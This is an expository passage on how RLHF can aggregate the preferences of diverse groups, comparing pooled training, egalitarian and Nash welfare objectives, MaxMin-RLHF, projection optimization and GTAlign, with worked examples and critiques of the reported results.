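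Response times are another source of information, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a standard psychological model of choices and response times to estimate average utility from anonymous data. The method assumes that everyone is equally cautious before answering, so it could overestimate how strongly hasty people feel.

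### When pooling is good enough

Pooling is practical because a developer needs only one reward model and doesn't have to decide which groups exist or ask raters which one they belong to. Dividing the data also leaves fewer comparisons for each estimate. When Aouad and colleagues sorted their simulated users into two clusters with separate rewards, the estimate of average utility was more accurate than with ordinary pooling, but it got worse again with three or five clusters.

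Pooling estimates average utility well if everybody's preferences are mild compared with the noise in their choices, because the Bradley–Terry curve is almost straight for small differences in utility. A preference of 1 unit produces a 73% choice probability, and a straight line would give 75%. At 3 units, the curve gives 95% and the line gives an impossible 125%. If nearly all individual choice probabilities lie between about 27% and 73%, the pooled result is close to average utility even when people disagree about which response is better. A developer can't check this from pooled percentages, since a 50% split may come from indifference or from two groups with strong, opposite preferences.

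Strong preferences do less harm when people share them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare lost by following a random person's choice is at most proportional to the average distance between individual preferences and the population's average preference. If disagreement is unlimited, the loss can be almost all of the attainable gain. In data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, they found that the loss was limited in all four cases and smaller where majorities were larger. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people, some people did worse than they would have with random responses. Some also did worse under the policy with the highest total welfare, so the problem isn't unique to pooling.

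When people disagree overall but agree within groups, a developer who knows the groups can give them different responses. Brodkey and colleagues train one policy that takes group membership into account, and the groups may overlap. They prove that a group's distortion approaches 1, meaning no loss, when nearly all its members share a favourite response that the policy is free to give. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone got the same policy from Nash learning.

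All these results take average utility as the standard. In the example with L, M and R, even a perfect estimate of average utility would give all three responses 1/2. An estimate of the average is therefore not enough for a developer who wants M because it gives everyone some utility. That developer also has to know how utilities differ between the two halves of the population.

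## How well do non-linear welfare objectives work in language-model training?

A developer who keeps each group's comparisons separate can choose a welfare function explicitly instead of accepting the one implied by pooled training. Since 2022, researchers have tried the egalitarian minimum, the Nash product and other power means on language models. In some experiments, both the lowest score and the average rose. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because giving low scores more weight would normally lower the average. In most of the experiments, learned reward models or other language models scored the answers.

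### Ranking candidate answers

The simplest way to apply a welfare function is to have a model write several answers and keep the one with the highest predicted welfare. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, did this to help small groups of people in the UK agree on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits:

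1. Four or five participants each write a short opinion.
2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reads the opinions and writes 16 statements that the group might endorse.
3. A reward model predicts how much each participant would agree with each statement, given that participant's own opinion.
4. A welfare function combines the predictions, and the statement with the highest welfare wins.

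The participants then rated the winning statements on a seven-point scale. In total, 3,211 people took part in training and evaluation. With the utilitarian rule, participants preferred the statements more than 70% of the time to those of models that had only received a prompt, and more than 65% of the time to the best opinion a participant had written. Participants were more likely to disagree with a statement if the model had not seen their opinion.

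In a separate experiment, Bakker and colleagues also compared welfare functions, including the egalitarian rule. They found no reliable difference in either the average agreement or the agreement of the participant who disagreed most.

At least two explanations are plausible. All 16 statements come from a model trained to write statements for the whole group, so the statement with the highest average may often also have the highest minimum. Prediction errors also affect the minimum more than the average, because the minimum depends on one person's predicted score. If five predictions have independent errors of similar size, the error in their average is typically less than half the error in any one of them.

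### Training for the worst-off group

Ranking can't make a model write a kind of answer it rarely produces. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, therefore built the egalitarian minimum into training. They assume that the comparisons come from several groups but that nobody has recorded who belongs to which. An expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between estimating each person's group and fitting a reward model for each group. Training then maximises the lowest expected reward among the groups, minus a KL penalty.

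Chakraborty and colleagues justify this with what they call an impossibility result. They prove a lower bound on how much worse a group with distinctive preferences does under a policy trained on one pooled reward than under a policy trained for that group alone. The bound is higher when the group is smaller or its preferences are more unusual.

The result shows that pooling has a drawback, but not that the egalitarian rule avoids it. If the groups disagree, no shared policy can give every group its favourite response. In the running example, with responses A (10, 2), B (6, 5), C (2, 6) and D (5, 4.5), one party could get 10 from its own policy and the other could get 6. The egalitarian choice gives each party 5.2, which is 4.8 less for the first and 0.8 less for the second.

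Chakraborty and colleagues' demonstration with film reviews is more persuasive. A majority wanted positive reviews and hardly cared about length, while a minority wanted concise reviews and hardly cared about sentiment. After training on a single reward, the model wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them concise. A review can be both positive and short, so the model could probably have served the minority with little loss to the majority. The researchers report that their method outperformed existing ones on GPT-2 and on Tulu2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

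A rule that maximises the minimum treats every group the same, whatever its size. If the algorithm splits one group into two, or merges a small minority into a larger group, the training objective changes. Developers therefore need to be confident in the grouping before they use this rule.

Later work has tried to make the approach less computationally demanding or less dependent on groups. According to Zhong and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Chanwoo Park and colleagues, *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, covers both personal and shared models. It proposes learning personal rewards through shared representations or clustering, and combining either people's rewards or their preferences. *MPO* (2025) criticises max-min training as unstable and computationally demanding, since it needs several reward models and further reinforcement learning. The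 paper instead proposes combining policies that developers have already trained for different preferences.

*Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes an approach that doesn't use groups, which is to learn a collection of reward functions that reproduces the disagreement in the data. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, about 70% of the reward functions should score it higher. A system could then pick one of the resulting policies at random, or show a user several good answers. But a developer who needs one shared answer still has to choose a welfare function.

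### Learning separate rewards from little data

If developers know which party each comparison came from, they can fit a reward model for each party, but each party may have supplied only a few comparisons. Zhong and colleagues assume that every party's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, and that all parties' weights combine a small number of shared patterns. With 24 features and three patterns, for example, a party's reward depends on only three numbers once the patterns are known. Developers can use the comparisons from all parties to estimate the patterns and still fit a separate reward for each party.

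The method then allows for errors in those rewards by working out a range of plausible rewards for each party, giving each policy a pessimistic score equal to the lowest welfare that fits those ranges, and choosing the policy with the highest score. Suppose a new response E has estimated values of (6, 6), but the second party has compared few responses like it, so its true value for that party could be as low as 3. B has estimated values of (6, 5), and its true value for the second party is almost certainly at least 4.5. If the first party's values are certain, the egalitarian rule would choose E on the estimates but B on the pessimistic values.

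Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

C × √((r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n)

Here, d is the number of features, r the number of shared patterns, M the number of parties and n the number of comparisons from each party. C is larger when the data contain little information about the responses the best policy would give. Quadrupling the data halves the bound. More parties also lower the bound, because the term with d shrinks as M grows.

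The same bound covers the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules, so in this setting the choice among them has little effect on how much data the developer needs. This is surprising for the Nash rule, which is very sensitive to errors in values near zero. Zhong and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a constant to every reward that keeps all values well above zero. They acknowledge that a different constant may produce a different policy, so the guarantee applies only after someone has chosen the constant.

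They also compare the result only with deterministic policies, which always give the same response to a prompt. In the running example, B is the best deterministic choice under both the Nash and egalitarian rules, because the mixtures that score higher, (6.33, 4.75) and (5.2, 5.2), are not available.

The method was tested in a simulation without a language model, with three situations, nine possible actions and 24 parties in three clusters with different preferences. Half of the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. The Nash version of the method came closer to the best Nash welfare than either fitting each party's reward separately or pooling. Separate fitting improved with more data, but pooling remained well short of the best, even when every party had equal weight.

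The Nash policy also scored higher than the pooled policy on the utilitarian and egalitarian measures, so the worst-off party gained without any loss in average welfare. A utilitarian policy based on the same separate rewards would have been a better baseline for measuring how much average welfare the Nash rule gives up.

### When preferences form a cycle

A reward model assigns each response a number, so it can't represent somebody who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Majority preferences can form such cycles too. For these cases, Zhong and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, a randomized policy that no other policy beats on average.

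Suppose response x beats y by a margin of 0.2 (60% to 40%), y beats z by 0.4 and z beats x by 0.6. The von Neumann winner gives x with probability 1/3, y with probability 1/2 and z with probability 1/6. Its average margin against x is 1/2 × (−0.2) + 1/6 × 0.6 = 0, and its margins against y and z are also 0. The most likely response is y because each response loses once, and y loses by the smallest margin.

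To find this policy from data, Zhong and colleagues average the parties' margins, subtract an allowance for uncertainty, and solve a two-player game. One player chooses a randomized policy and the other chooses the best reply to it. Zhong and colleagues prove that no rival can beat the resulting policy by more than an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If each party's preferences are consistent, the policy also rarely gives a response when there is another that every party finds at least as good.

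The guarantee weakens as the number of possible responses grows, so it isn't useful for a language model choosing among all possible texts. It could still apply to a short list of candidates.

A von Neumann winner also doesn't protect minorities. If 60% of people have the same favorite response, the policy always gives it. In the running example with two equally large groups, A beats every other response by a majority, so the von Neumann winner always gives A, at (10, 2). Zhong and colleagues likewise observe that, with one or two parties and Bradley–Terry choices, the von Neumann winner is the utilitarian choice.

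### Projection optimization

Training directly on a non-linear reward is expensive if a developer wants to try several welfare functions, because each one requires a new model. Xiong and Singh instead reach a non-linear goal through a series of weighted sums. Their method, projection optimization, works as follows:

1. The developer chooses an exponent p, importance weights α₁, …, αₘ that add up to 1, and a level c. The target set contains every vector of non-negative values z with (α₁z₁^p + … + αₘzₘ^p)^(1/p) ≥ c.
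2. The algorithm starts with a policy and estimates its value vector V. Each value is an expected reward minus a KL penalty.
3. It finds the point in the target set that is nearest to V, and subtracts V from it. The result shows how far each objective has to rise.
4. It rescales these gaps to add up to 1 and finds the policy that maximises the weighted sum with these weights.
5. It averages the new policy's value vector with the earlier ones and returns to step 3. At the end, it mixes all the policies in equal proportions.

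The idea comes from David Blackwell's 1956 approachability theorem, which concerns repeated games with several payoffs. A player can sometimes steer the average payoffs into a convex set by always pushing them towards the set's nearest point. The target set here is convex for every p up to 1.

In the running example, without a KL penalty, the egalitarian target with c = 5.2 contains every vector with at least 5.2 on both objectives. If the algorithm starts with equal weights, it chooses A. A falls short only on harmlessness, so the algorithm chooses C next, and the average is (6, 4). That is still too low on harmlessness, so it chooses C again. The average is now about (4.67, 4.67), so the gaps are equal and the algorithm returns to A.

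After seven rounds the mixture contains A three times and C four times, and scores about (5.43, 4.29). Its score will eventually approach (5.2, 5.2), but for now its minimum of about 4.29 is lower than the 5 that B alone would give.

In their experiments, Xiong and Singh use a faster version that averages the weights instead of the value vectors and measures the gap from the latest policy. In the example, the weight on helpfulness after each of the first five rounds is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The point (5.2, 5.2) is optimal at a weight of 1/5, but breaking the tie between B and C still requires a KL penalty.

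The faster version also needs almost no extra training, because it uses multi-objective decoding to combine the single-objective models.

Xiong and Singh prove that the original version converges, assuming rewards are weighted sums of known features and the data cover them well. The error from stopping after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, cautions that Blackwell's guarantee requires an exact best response at each step. Training a neural network finds only an approximate one, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

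### Does this produce Pareto-optimal policies?

Xiong and Singh remark that, for positive rewards, "aggregation yields Pareto optimality". They define the power mean on the rewards of a single response, but their algorithm optimises a policy's expected values. With some qualifications, the remark is true for expected values, but it is false for single responses.

Training on a non-linear welfare score for each response can produce a policy with a lower average on every reward than a random mix of unequal responses. For example, if three responses have rewards of (10, 1), (1, 10) and (4, 4), training on the geometric mean of each response's rewards selects (4, 4), but picking between the other two with equal probability averages (5.5, 5.5).

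With expected values, the remark holds if the exponents are finite and the importance weights are positive. If there is a KL penalty, closeness to the reference model must also count as an objective.

Projection optimization maximises the power mean only if c equals the highest attainable level. If c is too low, the algorithm can stop at a dominated policy. For example, under the egalitarian rule with c = 4, D is in the target set and so has distance zero, even though B dominates it. If c is too high, the algorithm finds the attainable point nearest to the target set, which may not be the point that maximises the power mean. With c = 10, the nearest point is about (6.16, 4.88).

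Xiong and Singh prove that under the egalitarian rule, an error in c causes only a limited loss. With two objectives, the lowest value falls short of the best possible minimum by at most about 2.4 times the error. A developer can also run the algorithm with several levels, which takes little compute if it requires no new training.

### Several groups with different requirements

Xiong and Singh extend the method to groups that care about the same objectives in different ways. Each group has its own exponent, importance weights and level, and therefore its own target set. The developer can pursue one of two goals.

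- Consensus means getting as close as possible to the region where all the target sets overlap. Suppose one group wants the average of helpfulness and harmlessness to be at least 5.5, and another wants both scores to be at least 5. B satisfies both groups.
- Minimising malfare means reducing a power mean of the groups' squared distances from their targets, with an exponent of at least 1. At 1 this is a weighted average, and a higher exponent gives more weight to the group that is furthest from its target.

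If the group that cares about both scores raised its requirement to 5.2, only (5.2, 5.2) would satisfy it, and the other group would reject that policy because its average score is too low. Both methods would then search for a compromise. That compromise depends on the groups' stated requirements, so a group may benefit from demanding more than it needs.

The developer also has to know how much each group cares about each objective. Xiong and Singh propose estimating this by asking people which objective differs most between two responses. The estimate accounts for how far apart the responses are on each objective.

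### Results for projection optimization

Xiong and Singh tested the faster version on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. They trained one model each for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, using existing reward models. The algorithm ran for seven rounds and estimated each value vector from 100 samples. With p = 0.5, they compared it with three other methods at five settings of the importance weights. The average distances from the target set over the five settings are:

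| Objectives | Projection optimization | Multi-objective decoding | Rewarded soups | Training on the power mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.17 |
| Harmlessness and humour | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 2.05 |

Projection optimization came closest to the target set on average for both pairs. Its advantage over multi-objective decoding was small for harmlessness and humour, and decoding did slightly better at one setting. The comparison also favours projection optimization because that method minimises the distance being measured. The other two linear methods kept their weights fixed, and different weights might have brought them closer to the target.

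Training directly on the power mean did worst, probably because of negative rewards. A power mean with p = 0.5 requires non-negative values, so Xiong and Singh replaced negative rewards with zero. This removed the model's incentive to make improvements that left a reward below zero.

The distances don't show what happened to the lower score. A separate comparison with max-min training does:

| Objectives | Method | Scores | Lowest | Average |
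|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, humour | Projection optimization | 1.097, 1.297 | 1.097 | 1.197 |
| Harmlessness, humour | Max-min training | 1.530, 1.146 | 1.146 | 1.338 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | Projection optimization | 0.034, 0.497 | 0.034 | 0.266 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | Max-min training | −0.135, 0.393 | −0.135 | 0.129 |

Xiong and Singh conclude that their method performs better. They judge methods by the minimum score across objectives, but their method has the higher minimum only for harmlessness and helpfulness. For both pairs of objectives, the method with the higher minimum also has the higher average. The comparison therefore shows which method trained better for each pair, but it doesn't show how much the average score must fall to raise the minimum.

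With two groups, projection optimization had a lower distance than a variant of max-min training at three of five settings for harmlessness and humour, and at four of five for harmlessness and helpfulness. The harmlessness and helpfulness result is weak evidence about consensus, because the second group's requirement, that neither score be negative, probably had almost no effect. Adding that group changed projection optimization's distances by at most 0.001.

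### Multiplying the scores of user and model

*GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a product with a sum more directly. Its method treats a conversation as a game between a user and a language model. Before answering, the model writes a table of how good each possible action, such as answering directly or asking for clarification, would be for both sides. It then picks an action that benefits both.

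Training rewards each response with √(U × L), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. This Cobb–Douglas function is equivalent to the Nash rule. The developers define the two scores as follows:

| Component | Weight in user's welfare | Weight in model's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Suitable length | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short reasoning time | 0.3 | 0 |
| Correct reasoning format and table | 0 | 0.4 |

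The model's "welfare" is a list of qualities the developers want from it, so the trade-off is between those qualities rather than between two parties. The two scores also overlap heavily, which leaves less room for conflict.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters, on four kinds of task. A larger language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the answers. The table compares training on the product with training on an equally weighted sum:

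| Task | User's welfare, sum | User's welfare, product | Model's welfare, sum | Model's welfare, product | Average, sum | Average, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.292 | 0.417 | 0.626 | 0.611 | 0.459 | 0.514 |
| Writing | 0.397 | 0.465 | 0.780 | 0.753 | 0.589 | 0.609 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618 | 0.656 | 0.798 | 0.816 | 0.708 | 0.736 |
| Safety | 0.620 | 0.622 | 0.804 | 0.824 | 0.712 | 0.723 |

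The user had the lower score in every case. Training on the product raised both the user's score and the average on all four tasks. The model's score fell slightly for mathematics and writing but rose for the other two.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the methods question by question. Across the four tasks, the answer from the model trained on the product dominated the answer from the model trained on the sum 488 times, and the reverse happened 78 times. In another 586 cases, each answer was better on one score. However, the model trained on the sum had a slightly higher hypervolume on writing and safety.

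### A fairer goal or better training?

The higher averages from training on the product in GTAlign are odd, because the sum and the average rank policies in the same order. A model trained perfectly on the sum would have the highest possible average, so a model trained on the product could at best match it. The model trained on the sum must not have reached the highest possible sum in training, or must have done worse on the test questions than in training.

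Training on a product may be easier in this case. When one score is low, a product gives a larger reward for improving it, which might keep the model from making only the easy gains in format. But chance or the training settings could also explain the difference. Repeating both kinds of training with several random seeds and trying other weights for the sum would help separate these explanations.

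The scoring is another weakness. Xiong and Singh measure success with learned rewards, so a model that has learned to exploit a reward model's errors can look better than it is. Zhu and colleagues rely on a language model for many of their scores. They also asked three people to rate answers from 1 to 5, and GTAlign averaged 4.15, compared with 3.73 for a model that had only imitated good answers. The raters didn't see answers from the model trained on the sum, so their ratings don't show whether people prefer answers from the model trained on the product.

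The null result from Bakker and colleagues deserves more weight than a result of its age normally would, because the raters were the people whose agreement the welfare function was supposed to predict, and the model was at least ten times as large as those in the two later experiments. But the experiment tested only ranking among 16 candidates, and training with a non-linear objective could have a larger effect.

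Most of these experiments also involve only two objectives at a time, such as harmlessness and humour, so the methods may not work for 50 groups of users. With more groups, the lowest score is more likely to reflect a measurement error, and raising it may require larger sacrifices from the others.

Some results also depend on arbitrary features of the reward scale. In the comparison between projection optimization and max-min training, if every harmlessness score were 0.2 higher, the minimum for harmlessness and humour would be 1.297 for projection optimization and still 1.146 for max-min training, so projection optimization would win instead. In their theory, Xiong and Singh fix the constant added to each reward by requiring every objective to have the same average under some baseline policy. This is reasonable, but it treats the baseline as equally good on every objective.

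### Incentives to misreport preferences

All these methods assume that people answer honestly. According to Zhong and colleagues, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption can fail. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. The paper finds that methods for serving diverse groups, including the pessimistic method above, need not be strategyproof.

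In the running example, a party could gain by understating the value of an option. If both parties are honest, the egalitarian choice gives each of them 5.2. If the first party claims that B is worth only 4.5 to it, when the true value is 6, that party appears worse off than it is, and the egalitarian rule selects A about 6% of the time and B otherwise. The first party's true value rises to about 6.24, while the second party's falls to 4.82.

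People can exaggerate their preferences even when they only compare responses, because more consistent choices imply stronger preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. The second party prefers B to A by 3 points, so an honest member would choose B about 95% of the time. If members chose B 99.99% of the time and were similarly consistent about the other responses, their estimated reward differences would be about three times as large. This would change the utilitarian choice from A to B and raise the second party's value from 2 to 5.

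A party gains less by exaggerating its preferences in pooled training, where a stronger preference can raise a choice probability only from 95% to nearly 100%. Separate rewards preserve more information about each party but also give it more influence over how the developer measures its preferences. The risk of exaggeration is probably small when thousands of unconnected people rate answers for pay, but it is greater when the parties are organisations that know how the developer will use their answers.

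Kleine Buening and colleagues also study the trade-off between honesty and welfare. A simple way to remove the incentive to lie is to pick a party at random and use the response it says it likes best, because each party then does best by naming its true favourite. In the running example, this method selects A and C half the time each, for an average of (6, 4), which B dominates.
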